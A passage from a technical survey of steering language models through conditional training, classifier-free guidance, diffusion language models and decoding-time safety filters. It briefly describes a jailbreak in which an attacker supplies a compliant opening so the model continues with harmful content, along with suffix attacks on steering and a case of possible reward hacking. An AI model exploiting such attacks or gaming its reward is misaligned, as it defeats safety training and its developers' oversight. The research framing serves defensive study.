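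The sharpening may also be partly a feature of GRPO. According to Talwar and colleagues, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found that GRPO is biased towards responses the model already ranks highly. Judging by its subtitle, the paper aims to lift GRPO "beyond distribution sharpening". If a change to the algorithm can do that, the results for standard GRPO don't show a limit of reinforcement learning in general.

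Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. The softmax gives every token some probability, so an untrained model could in principle produce any response, including a proof it would write once in a trillion attempts. Training that makes such a proof common only shifts probability between responses, but no realistic amount of sampling from the untrained model would have found the proof. Researchers therefore usually ask whether the untrained model can solve a problem within a given number of attempts, and the answer depends on how many attempts are allowed.

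That test can mislead in another way. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards a mild power distribution (α = 1.5) without using any information about which answers were correct, and the model solved more problems than before when given many attempts. So training may only have sharpened a model that solves more problems afterwards. A model that solves fewer may still have learned some new methods while losing variety elsewhere.

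Karan and Du's comparison also covers a narrow range of training, since it used small models from 2024 that GRPO had trained on one collection of mathematics problems with known answers. Their results show that sampling can replace much of that training, but not how much it could replace when reinforcement learning runs longer and covers a wider range of tasks. Such training gives a model more opportunity to find and repeat solutions that it would rarely have produced before.

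## Training a model so that it can be guided, and training on guided output

Power sampling and text guidance both use a model without modifying it. A developer who expects to steer a model later can prepare it with conditional training, in which the training text is labelled with its qualities. The model learns what text with each label looks like, and the user picks a label when the model runs. Conditional training changes the weights, but only once, because a new goal then needs a different label instead of another training run.

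### Control tokens

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled text from the start of training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored every sentence (or line, for code) with an automatic classifier and put a control token in front of it, "good" if the score passed a threshold and "bad" if not. To get good text, a user starts the output with the good token. The model also learns to generate control tokens, so the sampler has to block them. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes setting the probability of both tokens to zero in the experiments on offensive text and personal data.

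Deleting the bad text would be simpler than conditional training, but the model would lose whatever else that text could teach it. Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with deletion and three other objectives, using models of 124 million parameters. The average toxicity score of the output was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Deletion did better only at making Python code follow a style guide. Introducing the control tokens only in a final stage of fine-tuning reduced toxicity much less than using them throughout training. However, the same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, so these figures would not show any errors the models had learned from it.

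A label helps because it leaves the model with less to infer about what kind of document it is continuing. Without a label, the model has to infer this from the text so far, so whoever writes the prompt can influence the inference, and a few rude sentences may be enough to make more rudeness likely. However, Korbak and colleagues' labels are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text, so later text can still weaken their effect.

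*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moved the labels into a separate network, which the text generator can read but cannot alter. It also replaced the two labels with 844, covering many subjects and styles. To produce these labels, the researchers ran Google's Gemma 3 over the training text and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into simpler parts, to record which features were active. During training they spliced documents together, so that the earlier text was a poor guide to what came next and the model had to rely on the labels. If the user sets no labels, the model predicts its own for each stretch of text.

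They then attacked the steered model, which has 3 billion parameters, by adding a suffix to the user's request to try to remove the steered concept from the answer. When another language model wrote the suffixes, steering through the labels kept 92% of its strength, while instructions in the prompt of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept 26% of theirs. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning defeated 2 of 37 concepts on the steered model and 11 of 33 on Pythia-2.8B, an older model that Castillo and colleagues had fine-tuned to follow labels in its prompt. In a smaller experiment, where both models had the same training data and about 400 million parameters, steering through the separate channel again resisted attacks better.

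This robustness requires labelled training text, and Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough for a training run without repetition would take about half as much computation as the training itself. They labelled less text and repeated it nearly ten times, which they blame for their model's score of 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia. An attacker who could write directly into the network's internal states still removed most of the steering.

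### Several qualities at once

SteerLM (2023) fine-tunes a language model on responses that each have several labels. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes the method, developers first train a model on human ratings to predict attributes such as helpfulness and humour. They use it to rate a large set of existing responses, then fine-tune a language model to write each response given the prompt and the response's ratings. *HelpSteer* used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to predict nine attributes on a scale from 0 to 4, and fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model. After training, a user can request particular ratings, such as 4 for helpfulness and 0 for humour.

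*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses scores from reward models instead. It writes them into the prompt to one decimal place, rescaled so that 0 is the dataset average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Training pairs poor responses with their low scores, so the model can learn from them without imitating them when a user asks for high scores.

Users may find it easier to weight each goal by importance than to name target scores, so Yang and colleagues convert the weights into target scores. With two goals, a goal with at least half of the total weight gets the highest score in the data as its target, and a goal with less than half gets a target in proportion to its weight. If a user puts 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the prompt specifies the highest helpfulness score and a harmlessness score 60% of the way from the lowest to the highest.

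They used Llama 2 7B to compare this with reinforcement learning, which needed a separate run for each balance between the goals. The table gives the computing time for two goals. Rewarded Soups trains one model per goal and averages the models' weights.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, five balances | 1,477 |
| Rewarded Soups | 623 |
| Rewards-in-Context, existing data only | 54 |
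| Rewards-in-Context, two further rounds | 153 |

Rewards-in-Context also reached better combinations of scores than either alternative, although the scores came from the same reward models that had labelled the training data. The time saved depends on how many balances a developer wants. One reinforcement learning run took about 295 hours, so for a single balance Rewards-in-Context would save about half the time instead of nine-tenths.

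Rewards-in-Context probably did better on summaries partly because it started from untuned Llama 2, which wrote summaries that were faithful to the original post. The reinforcement learning runs started from a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, which made its summaries less faithful.

Users can misuse the labels they are allowed to set. Yang and colleagues warn that a malicious user could ask for a low harmlessness score, and that every form of conditional training has this risk.

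### When the requested label is rare

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 responses, of which 2,000 have top marks for detail and 2,000 have top marks for brevity, but only four have both. If a user asks for both, the result depends on what the model learned from those four examples and on its ability to combine the two labels. The combination may even be impossible, and nothing in the training ensures that the output will indicate this.

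Conditional training also never checks whether the model's own writing matches the label. *HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies this gap in the original SteerLM and describes a second version, which samples several responses from the first and trains the model towards those that fit the requested attributes. In one comparison, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that a SteerLM model had moved far from its supervised starting model and produced text with very high perplexity. The comparison used a reimplementation with several changes, so the original method may have been more stable.

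Yang and colleagues generate more examples of rare labels. After the first round of training, they ask the model for the maximum on every reward except one, which they set at random. They score 20,000 new responses, discard any that fall below the 70th percentile on all of the rewards, and fine-tune on the rest along with a similar selection of the original data. The model could then reach better combinations of scores.

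But more examples don't always help. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, point out that Yang and colleagues' method can still fail when a user wants one quality high and another low but the two usually rise and fall together, because the data contains few examples of that combination. With guidance, a user can instead go beyond the data by asking for a common label and exaggerating its effect.

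### Guidance as policy improvement

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, connected this exaggeration to reinforcement learning. They work with policies, which give the probability of each action in a given situation. A language model is a policy whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next token. The advantage of an action, A, is the expected reward from taking that action and then following the policy, minus the expected reward from following the policy from the start.

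Their theorem concerns a new policy of the form

π(action) ∝ π_ref(action) × f(A)

If f is bounded, never negative and never decreases as the advantage rises, the new policy's expected total reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. Reweighting by f moves probability towards actions with a higher advantage, so the average advantage in any situation can't fall below zero. A policy that meets this condition in every situation has at least the reference policy's expected total reward, by a standard result in reinforcement learning.

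To apply the theorem, a developer labels actions in the training data so that the probability of the label "good" is proportional to f(A). A policy trained on this data can act with or without a label. By the CFG rule, guidance towards "good" then samples from π_ref × f(A)^γ. The theorem's conditions still hold when f is raised to a positive power, so the guarantee covers every positive γ. If f is an exponential, the guided policy is the solution of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, with γ in place of 1/β. A developer can therefore train once and choose the degree of improvement afterwards, as in decoding-time realignment.

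In the next example, a policy has three possible actions, and each action's value is the expected reward after taking it. One label marks actions whose value is above the policy's average of 1.9. The other label is graded, and its probability is a quarter of the action's value.

| Action | Value | Reference policy | Better-than-average label, any γ | Graded label, γ = 1 | Graded label, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
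| Poor | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Fair | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Best | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| **Average value** | | **1.9** | **2.8** | **2.6** | **3.6** |

The better-than-average label improves the policy, but in theory raising γ should change nothing further, because f is either 0 or 1 and both stay the same when raised to a power. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this, but γ did have an effect in the experiments where they used this label. One possible reason is that guided diffusion doesn't sample from its stated target even when its predictions are exact, as Bradley and Nakkiran showed.

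The theorem also compares the guided policy only with the reference policy, so it doesn't guarantee that γ = 3 will beat γ = 1. It assumes that the advantages are correct and the sampling is exact.

The experiments used simulated robots and mazes, with diffusion-like policies that turn noise into a movement. In one set, the label was the goal a robot should reach, and the training data were recorded movements with no estimates of value. Raising γ from 1 to 3 increased the success rate on 17 of 24 tasks and lowered it on 3. In the largest maze, where the robot was replaced by a simple point, success rose from 4% to 30%. Many of the other changes were no larger than the variation between runs, and on some tasks performance fell again when γ was too high.

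### Weighting many labels by their reward

A single "good" label fixes the goal before training. Peysakhovich and Berman instead label each text with a list of properties, y, and let the user supply any reward function r(y) after training. The user does not have to know which combination of properties is best. For example, a chemist may know how much solubility is worth giving up for a less toxic drug, but not what the ideal compromise is.

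Their derivation starts from the Q function, the reward to expect if the model writes a particular token and then continues as usual:

Q(token) = Σ_y r(y) × P(y | text so far + token)

This is what a value function predicts, but here no one has to train one. Bayes' rule turns the probability of the properties into a ratio of two predictions that the language model can make:

Q(token) = Σ_y r(y) × P(y | text so far) × π(token | text so far, y) / π(token | text so far)

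Each ratio is a guidance term that divides the prediction with label y by the prediction without it. The goal is to multiply the model's probability for each token by Q^γ.

Several approximations make this practical. Language models work with logarithms, so the method averages the logarithms of the ratios instead of taking the logarithm of their average. This understates the value of a token that some labels make much more likely and others much less. The method also uses a fixed set of labels drawn from the data, because there are too many possible labels to try them all. It doesn't adjust their weights as the text develops, so a label the text has already ruled out still counts.

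Finally, the method standardises the rewards within the set, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The rule becomes

guided log-probability = log π(token) + γ × average over y of [standardised reward × (log π(token | y) − log π(token))]

Suppose a restaurant review so far reads "The soup was", and the model gives "superb" and "fine" a probability of 0.5 each. Enthusiastic and lukewarm reviews are equally likely, with rewards of 3 and 1. The probability of "superb" is 0.8 with the enthusiastic label and 0.2 with the lukewarm one. Q is then 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6 for "superb" and 1.4 for "fine", so exact weighting at γ = 1 gives "superb" a probability of 0.65. The practical rule uses the standardised rewards, +1 and −1, and gives "superb" a probability of 0.8.

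Standardised rewards sum to zero, so the unlabelled prediction cancels out of the average. This leaves a contrast between well-rewarded and poorly rewarded labels, similar to the one between the expert and anti-expert in DExperts. Standardising also makes some weights negative, which the rule's derivation does not cover, because its step from ratios to logarithms requires non-negative weights.

### A test on molecules

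Peysakhovich and Berman tested the method on drug-like molecules, which chemists can write as strings of characters. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on about 10 billion tokens of molecules, with each molecule preceded by up to 25 properties such as weight and the number of rings. They left out properties at random so the model could also work from a partial list. The model wrote valid molecules more than 99% of the time and matched over 95% of the requested properties.

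They then chose 24 reward functions, such as one for moderate-weight molecules that dissolve well but can also pass through membranes. For each, they compared guidance with reinforcement learning and with asking for the label that had the highest reward. In the table, 0 is the unsteered model's average reward and 1 is the reward of the best label.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, 2 labels | 0.16 | 0.17 |
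| Guidance, 8 labels | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Guidance, 64 labels | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Asking for the best label | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Two reward functions with no upper limit account for much of reinforcement learning's lead in the last of its three rows. It scored 2.84 and 2.10 on them by generating molecules unlike anything in the training data, and Peysakhovich and Berman are unsure whether to call that success or reward hacking. Without those two functions, the mean scores would be about 0.61 for reinforcement learning and 0.53 for guidance with 64 labels. Reinforcement learning also benefited from tuning, with 16 combinations of settings tried for each reward function, while guidance used one set throughout.

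Asking for the best label beat guidance with 64 labels on 20 of the 24 functions. But the user has to know the best label, and these functions were simple enough for the researchers to find it by inspection. On the other four, the best label combined properties that rarely occur together. For a reward that favoured drug-like molecules that don't dissolve easily in fat, asking for the best label scored −0.14, worse than no steering, while guidance scored 0.59.

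Guidance also has trouble with rare targets. On the reward for macrocycles (molecules built around an unusually large ring), it scored only 0.21, compared with 1.23 for the best label. Its labels came from ordinary molecules, so probably few described anything like a macrocycle.

Each label requires a forward pass for every token, so with 64 labels plus the unlabelled prediction, the model runs 65 times per token. That may be acceptable for a short string from a small model, when the alternative is a new training run for each reward. Long answers from a large model would take far more compute.

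The result is not evidence about chatbots either. Peysakhovich and Berman chose molecules because they found few real trade-offs in the standard datasets of human preferences. For instance, helpfulness and humor are mostly independent in those datasets, and harmful responses are rare.

### Putting guidance back into the weights

A developer who settles on one reward function can avoid the extra passes by training the model to reproduce its own guided output, which is called distillation. Peysakhovich and Berman had the model write molecules, computed the guided probabilities for every token with eight labels at γ = 2, and adjusted the weights to bring the model's ordinary predictions closer to those probabilities. After 50 steps of this, they began reinforcement learning.

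The median reward rose much faster than without this preparation. The best of four molecules also kept improving during reinforcement learning, so the model wasn't just becoming more consistent and losing its best results.

Continuing distillation past the first steps improved the model little, and the model eventually broke down. The researchers also tried alternating distillation with 500-step periods of reinforcement learning, which helped on some reward functions early on but was generally unstable. They suspect that the labelled predictions go out of date, because reinforcement learning changes what the model writes without a label but doesn't teach it what the labels mean for these new molecules. Continued training on labelled examples might fix this, but they left that to later work.

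Guidance can also improve reinforcement learning without supplying any text to imitate. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit or blame, whether it is a crucial step in a calculation or a comma. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* proposes GCPO, which weights tokens differently. For each token in a finished response, GCPO computes the KL divergence between the model's predictions under the normal prompt and under a negative one. It then ranks the tokens by this divergence and scales the training signal from zero for the least affected token to full strength for the most affected.

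For questions about pictures, the negative prompt is the original question with an added instruction to give a wrong answer. The responses come from ordinary sampling, so the trained model doesn't need a second pass when it is used. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images as well as text. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and VPPO favours the tokens that depend most on the picture.

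| Test | Before this training | DAPO | VPPO | GCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 67.7 | 76.5 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| MathVision | 37.8 | 44.4 | 55.9 | 56.9 |
| MM12K | 68.8 | 75.1 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| LogicVista | 50.1 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | 33.7 | 50.5 | 52.4 | 55.3 |

Giving tokens unequal credit clearly helped, but VPPO, which uses no wrong-answer prompt, achieved most of the same gain over DAPO. On an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VPPO led on MathVision, 33.3% to 31.6%.

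Accuracy depended a good deal on the negative prompt. On MM12K, a set of mathematics questions with pictures, the older model reached 83.1% with the wrong-answer instruction and 82.3% with a bare request to answer the question. With an empty prompt it reached 76.9%, below the 82.1% it got from DAPO with equal credit for every token.

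## Guidance in language models that generate by diffusion

The language models discussed so far are autoregressive: they write tokens in order, without revising earlier ones. Diffusion language models work on the whole response over several steps, as an image generator does with a picture. Classifier-free guidance therefore fits them more naturally, although it still needs changes to work on text.

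### How a masked diffusion model writes

A masked diffusion model learns to predict missing tokens from the text on both sides. During training, a special mask token replaces a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts the originals. To answer a prompt, the model starts with a response of only mask tokens. One forward pass gives probabilities for every masked position at once. The sampler keeps the model's most confident predictions, leaves the other positions masked, and runs the model again on the updated text.

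LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, works this way. If it writes 256 tokens in 256 steps, it keeps one token per step. With 64 steps it keeps four at a time, which is faster but more error-prone, because the sampler chooses the four independently. Suppose "We ordered" should continue with "green curry" or "fried rice", each half the time. If the sampler fills both gaps in one step, half of its outputs will be "green rice" or "fried curry".

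Guidance can adjust the predictions for every unfilled position at every step. For example, in the second line of a couplet, a diffusion model could generate the rhyming word first and fit the rest of the line around it, whereas an autoregressive model has to generate the earlier words first.

But a masked model can't revise a token it has kept, so early mistakes remain. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) therefore also develops a uniform diffusion model, which starts from random tokens instead of masks. It can replace any token at any step, including one it has already changed.

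### Guidance without a gradient

The small gradient steps of image guidance don't work on tokens, so Schiff and colleagues reweight the probabilities at each position instead. Their classifier-free rule scores each token by (probability with the condition)^γ / (probability without it)^(γ−1), as Sanchez and colleagues did for the next token of an autoregressive model. The classifier-based rule is the counterpart of FUDGE:

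guided probability ∝ probability without the condition × (chance of the condition with this token in place)^γ

A classifier trained on partly corrupted text estimates the last factor.

Suppose the prompt asks for a complaint about a restaurant, and the response so far is "The soup was ___, so we left ___." Only three tokens can fill the first gap.

| Token | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Classifier's chance of a complaint | Guided, γ = 2 |
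|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.39 |
| late | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| good | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The classifier-free scores are 0.30² / 0.10 = 0.90 for "late", 0.625 for "cold" and 0.08 for "good". The classifier-based scores are 0.081, 0.056 and 0.007, which give the same guided probabilities after rescaling. The two rules agree here because the classifier's estimates match the language model's exactly, which would not happen with two separately trained networks.

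Guidance can also change which gap the sampler fills first. Suppose the best token for the second gap has a probability of 0.52 with or without guidance. Without guidance, the best token for the first gap has a probability of only 0.50, so the sampler fills the second gap first. With guidance, "late" has a probability of 0.56 in the first gap, so the sampler fills that gap first.

Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models*, apply guidance to rates instead of probabilities. They treat time as continuous and give every possible change of a token a rate, which determines how soon it is likely to happen. Guidance multiplies the rate by

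(chance of the condition after the change / chance before it)^γ

The method does not rescale these rates to a fixed total, so guidance also affects how quickly gaps fill. In the example, where the chance of a complaint before the change is 0.30, the guided rates for the first gap add up to 1.6 times their original total, so the gap tends to fill sooner. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) describes the two groups' methods as the main approaches to classifier-free guidance for discrete diffusion.

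A classifier scores a whole text, so exact guidance in discrete time would have to consider every combination of tokens that could change in one step. Schiff and colleagues avoid this by assuming that guidance can treat each position separately. In continuous time, two tokens never change at exactly the same moment, so the sampler only has to consider texts that differ by one token. Nisonoff and colleagues therefore call their guidance exact, although a computer still has to simulate the process in finite steps. When γ is above 1, finished texts also need not follow the distribution that raises the classifier's probability to the power γ, for much the same reason that Bradley and Nakkiran found with images.

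### Making the classifier affordable

Even if only one token changes at a time, the classifier would have to score every possible change at each step, which is about 7.7 million changes for a 256-token response with a vocabulary of 30,000.

Both groups use the same shortcut. The classifier receives each token as a long list of numbers, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The network can also process fractions, so it has a gradient even though no real text corresponds to them. The approximation is

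change in log chance ≈ gradient × change in the list

One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible change. But replacing a token is a large change, so a linear estimate may be inaccurate. In the restaurant example, the true changes in the log probability of a complaint are 0.22 for "cold", 1.10 for "late" and −0.92 for "good". If the gradient estimates were 0.2, 0.7 and −0.6, guidance at γ = 2 would give "cold" a probability of 0.52 and "late" 0.35, reversing the order that the true changes would produce.

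The two groups got different results with the shortcut. Schiff and colleagues steered a masked model towards drug-like molecules. With the full classifier calculation at γ = 1, the new molecules averaged 0.56 on a drug-likeness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the training data. With the shortcut they averaged 0.46, so the whole benefit was lost. However, the shortcut was more stable at high guidance strengths. At γ = 6 it produced about 96 valid molecules in 1,024 attempts, while the full calculation produced almost none. Nisonoff and colleagues found that the shortcut matched exact guidance in most of their tests.

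### Tests on DNA, molecules and proteins

Neither group tested guidance on ordinary text. In their largest experiment, Schiff and colleagues used classifier-free guidance with an autoregressive, a masked and a uniform model to generate DNA sequences of 32,768 letters for ten species. They used one classifier to check whether each sequence matched the requested species. This gives an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. They used another to distinguish generated sequences from real ones. It scores 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it is always right, so lower scores are better.

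| Model | F1, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | Told from real DNA, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Masked diffusion | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Uniform diffusion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

Only the uniform model's sequences continued to match the species better as guidance grew stronger. Schiff and colleagues write that the model's metrics improve, but its sequences also became much easier to tell from real DNA. At γ = 2, both diffusion models did better than the autoregressive model on both measures, and they took 512 steps where it took 32,768.

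The uniform model also did best at generating new molecules with many rings. In 1,024 attempts, it produced 216 valid molecules that were not in the training data, compared with 78 from the autoregressive model and 60 from the masked one. All three sets averaged about five rings per molecule, against 1.7 in the data.

The ranking reverses on ordinary language. On a large collection of news text, the autoregressive model had a perplexity of 22.3, the masked model at most 27.0, and the uniform model, which responds best to guidance, at most 31.3. Schiff and colleagues attribute the uniform model's weaker result to the large vocabulary, which increases the number of possible original tokens when generation starts from random ones.

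Nisonoff and colleagues guided a protein model to design sequences that would fold into a given shape and be at least as stable as the natural protein. Exact guidance had or tied for the highest success rate on seven of eight proteins. However, they scored stability with their own prediction model, and the guidance was based on the same model, so laboratory tests might show smaller gains.

### Hiding the doubtful tokens

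*Guidance for Diffusion Language Models*, an informal write-up by Shenoy and Tam, adapts a simple existing approach to text by guiding a diffusion model through contrast with a weaker one. This improved perplexity only modestly, and a version modelled on contrastive decoding often produced nothing but exclamation marks.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking*, changed the input to the second forward pass of classifier-free guidance (CFG). Ordinary CFG runs this pass without the prompt. For the same pass, adaptive CFG measures the model's confidence at every position that already holds a token and masks the 70% with the lowest confidence. The difference between the two passes' predictions then guides the choice of tokens for the positions that are still empty. The masked tokens are restored before the next step. As written,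 the algorithm can also mask prompt tokens, although the paper elsewhere mentions only generated ones.

Li and colleagues say that this makes the model reconsider its doubtful choices, but their formula suggests that it instead makes the rest of the text fit those choices more closely. Guidance exaggerates whatever the hidden tokens contribute to the prediction. If the model is unsure about "soup" in "The soup was ___", and hiding "soup" makes "hot" less likely, then guidance makes "hot" more likely and leaves "soup" unchanged.

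The table gives accuracy on five of the ten tests. ARC-C is a set of school science questions.

| Test | LLaDA, no guidance | Ordinary CFG | Adaptive CFG | Dream-7B, no guidance | Adaptive CFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 69.7 |
| ARC-C | 45.5 | 46.3 | 47.8 | 59.8 | 60.8 |
| GSM8K | 70.7 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| GPQA | 26.1 | 29.4 | 33.3 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Sudoku | 35.0 | 34.0 | 42.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |

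Ordinary CFG raised LLaDA's average across all ten tests by only 0.2 points and lowered its score on half of them. Adaptive CFG raised every score, by 2.5 points on average. Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model, gained eight points on Sudoku but at most 1.2 on any other test, and it lost 0.8 on WinoGrande. LLaDA's large gain on GPQA started from 26.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Li and colleagues give no error margins, so many of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

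The strength of guidance mattered little on ARC-C, where accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 47.8% from γ = 1.5 to γ = 3. (Li and colleagues count guidance strength from 0, so their values of γ are lower by 1.) The share of tokens hidden mattered more. Accuracy was 45.9% when the method hid 10% of tokens and 46.0% when it hid 90%.

### Learning when to guide

All of these methods keep the guidance strength γ constant throughout generation. Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, used reinforcement learning to find a schedule for it. They kept LLaDA's weights frozen and used PPO to train a separate network, with roughly 20,000 weights, to set γ at 30 points during generation. This network took as input how far generation had progressed, how much of the task was complete and how confident LLaDA was. It could choose from 13 values of γ between 1 and 4, and it received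 a reward only for the finished text.

After training, Zhou and Van de Cruys averaged the network's choices over many runs to produce a list of 30 strengths that can be reused for the same task without the network. The strengths vary from step to step but no longer depend on the particular text.

They trained a schedule for each of four tasks and tested it on 500 new examples. The table compares each schedule with the best constant guidance strength, using 60 generation steps. Perplexity is measured with GPT-2, and lower is better.

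| Task | Success, constant γ | Success, learned schedule | Perplexity, constant γ | Perplexity, learned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ten given words in a sentence | 71.4% | 74.6% | 61.3 | 56.2 |
| Shorten a sentence to 40–80% of its length | 76.0% | 92.8% | 301.9 | 205.6 |
| Turn a positive review negative | 99.0% | 99.4% | 184.7 | 145.2 |
| Turn a negative review positive | 32.8% | 40.2% | 137.2 | 110.1 |

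The improvement in shortening sentences is large, but the 3.2-point gain on the keyword task could be chance. The best hand-made schedule reached 87.2% on shortening, but its perplexity was 378.9. The learned schedules had an advantage on perplexity because it was part of the reward.

For keywords and length, the learned guidance strength rose during the first half of generation and then fell. For sentiment, it started high and declined. Simple falling schedules had succeeded at most 27.0% of the time at making reviews positive, so the exact strengths matter as well as whether they rise or fall.

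Some of the text was still poor. With a constant strength and only 30 steps, LLaDA described a ship carrying "tons tons long tons of valuable cargo". The repetition disappeared from this example with 60 steps, which suggests that filling too many gaps at once partly caused it.

This method falls between guidance and fine-tuning. It needs a reward and a training run for each new task, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, but the training sets only the strength of guidance. Zhou and Van de Cruys did not fine-tune LLaDA on the same rewards, so their results don't show how much of the possible improvement a guidance schedule can achieve.

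### How diffusion models compare with autoregressive ones

Diffusion language models have improved quickly. Shenoy and Tam described the best ones they knew as competitive only with older autoregressive models such as GPT-2, and only on some tasks. In Li and colleagues' comparison, LLaDA without guidance scored 65.9% on MMLU, about the same as Meta's Llama 3 8B at 65.4%. It did better than Llama on GSM8K, with 70.7% against 53.1%. Qwen2 7B beat both models on both tests, with 70.3% on MMLU and 80.2% on GSM8K. But these autoregressive models date from 2024 and, at 7 or 8 billion parameters, were small even then.

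In 2026, Zhou and Van de Cruys report that diffusion models still lag behind large autoregressive ones. They attribute the gap to the autoregressive models' stronger language modelling and more mature decoding methods. They add that guidance can reduce repetition and loss of fluency in diffusion models but can't fully make up for them. For most text, a developer would therefore probably gain more from a stronger autoregressive model than from adding guidance to a diffusion model.

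## Decoding-time control as a safety measure

Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but attackers keep finding ways around that training. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) describes a common weakness called shallow alignment, in which a model's refusal often depends on the first few tokens of its response, such as "I cannot". If an attacker supplies a compliant opening instead, the model tends to continue with the harmful answer.

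Decoding-time safety methods keep checking a response after its opening. They use a safety score, or a second model trained for safety, to shift probability away from continuations that are likely to end in harm. These are the same techniques as the value functions and model differences in earlier sections. Because most requests to a chatbot are harmless, a method that blocks attacks can still do damage by spoiling or refusing ordinary answers.

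### Blocking tokens that lead to harm

Controlled Decoding reweights every token by its predicted value, even when all the likely continuations are safe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proposes intervening only when a token is likely to lead to an unsafe response. A value function estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe. The sampler rejects any token whose value is below a threshold c, and the other tokens keep their original relative probabilities.

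Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's locked door, the response so far is "To do that, you", and only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Model | Chance of a safe response | Filtered, c = 0.5 | Controlled Decoding, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| need | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| should | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| cannot | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

If all three values had been above 0.5, the filter would have changed nothing, while Controlled Decoding would still have favoured "cannot".

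The filter sometimes interrupts a response that would have turned out safe, and Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. If the values are exact, text whose value has fallen below c ends safely less than a fraction c of the time. So for every unsafe response that the filter interrupts, it interrupts at most c/(1 − c) safe ones. If a share p of the model's responses to a prompt are safe, the filter disturbs at most this share of them:

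c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

With p = 0.86 and c = 0.5, the limit is 16%.

Learned values are not exact, so in practice the researchers set c from data. They choose the highest threshold that would have interrupted at most a chosen share, α, of held-out responses known to be safe. This works with any value function, but a poor one forces a low threshold that blocks little. The guarantee also limits only needless interruptions, not the number of harmful responses that get through.

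The table shows the percentage of harmless responses on two sets of prompts, Anthropic's preference dataset and BeaverTails, a collection built for safety research.

| Safe responses the filter may disturb (α) | Anthropic | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| 5% | 83.0 | 86.5 |
| 25% | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| 45% | 93.5 | 90.0 |
| 65% | 96.0 | 92.5 |
| 85% | 96.0 | 95.0 |

At α = 5%, the filter had no measurable effect, given standard errors of about 2 points. To roughly halve the number of harmful responses, a developer would have to let the filter disturb up to 45% of the safe responses on Anthropic's prompts and up to 65% on BeaverTails. A disturbed response is not necessarily a refusal or even a worse answer. On a third dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the share of harmless responses rose from 76% to 93.5% at α = 85%.

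At the same level of safety, the filtered responses were about as helpful as those from ARGS, Controlled Decoding and a third method, or somewhat more helpful. The exception was PKU-SafeRLHF, where the filter had no advantage. The filtered responses also stayed closer to what the model would have written without intervention. But the helpfulness judge was instructed to count every moral refusal as unhelpful, including a refusal to help with a crime, so these results do not separate needless refusals from justified ones.

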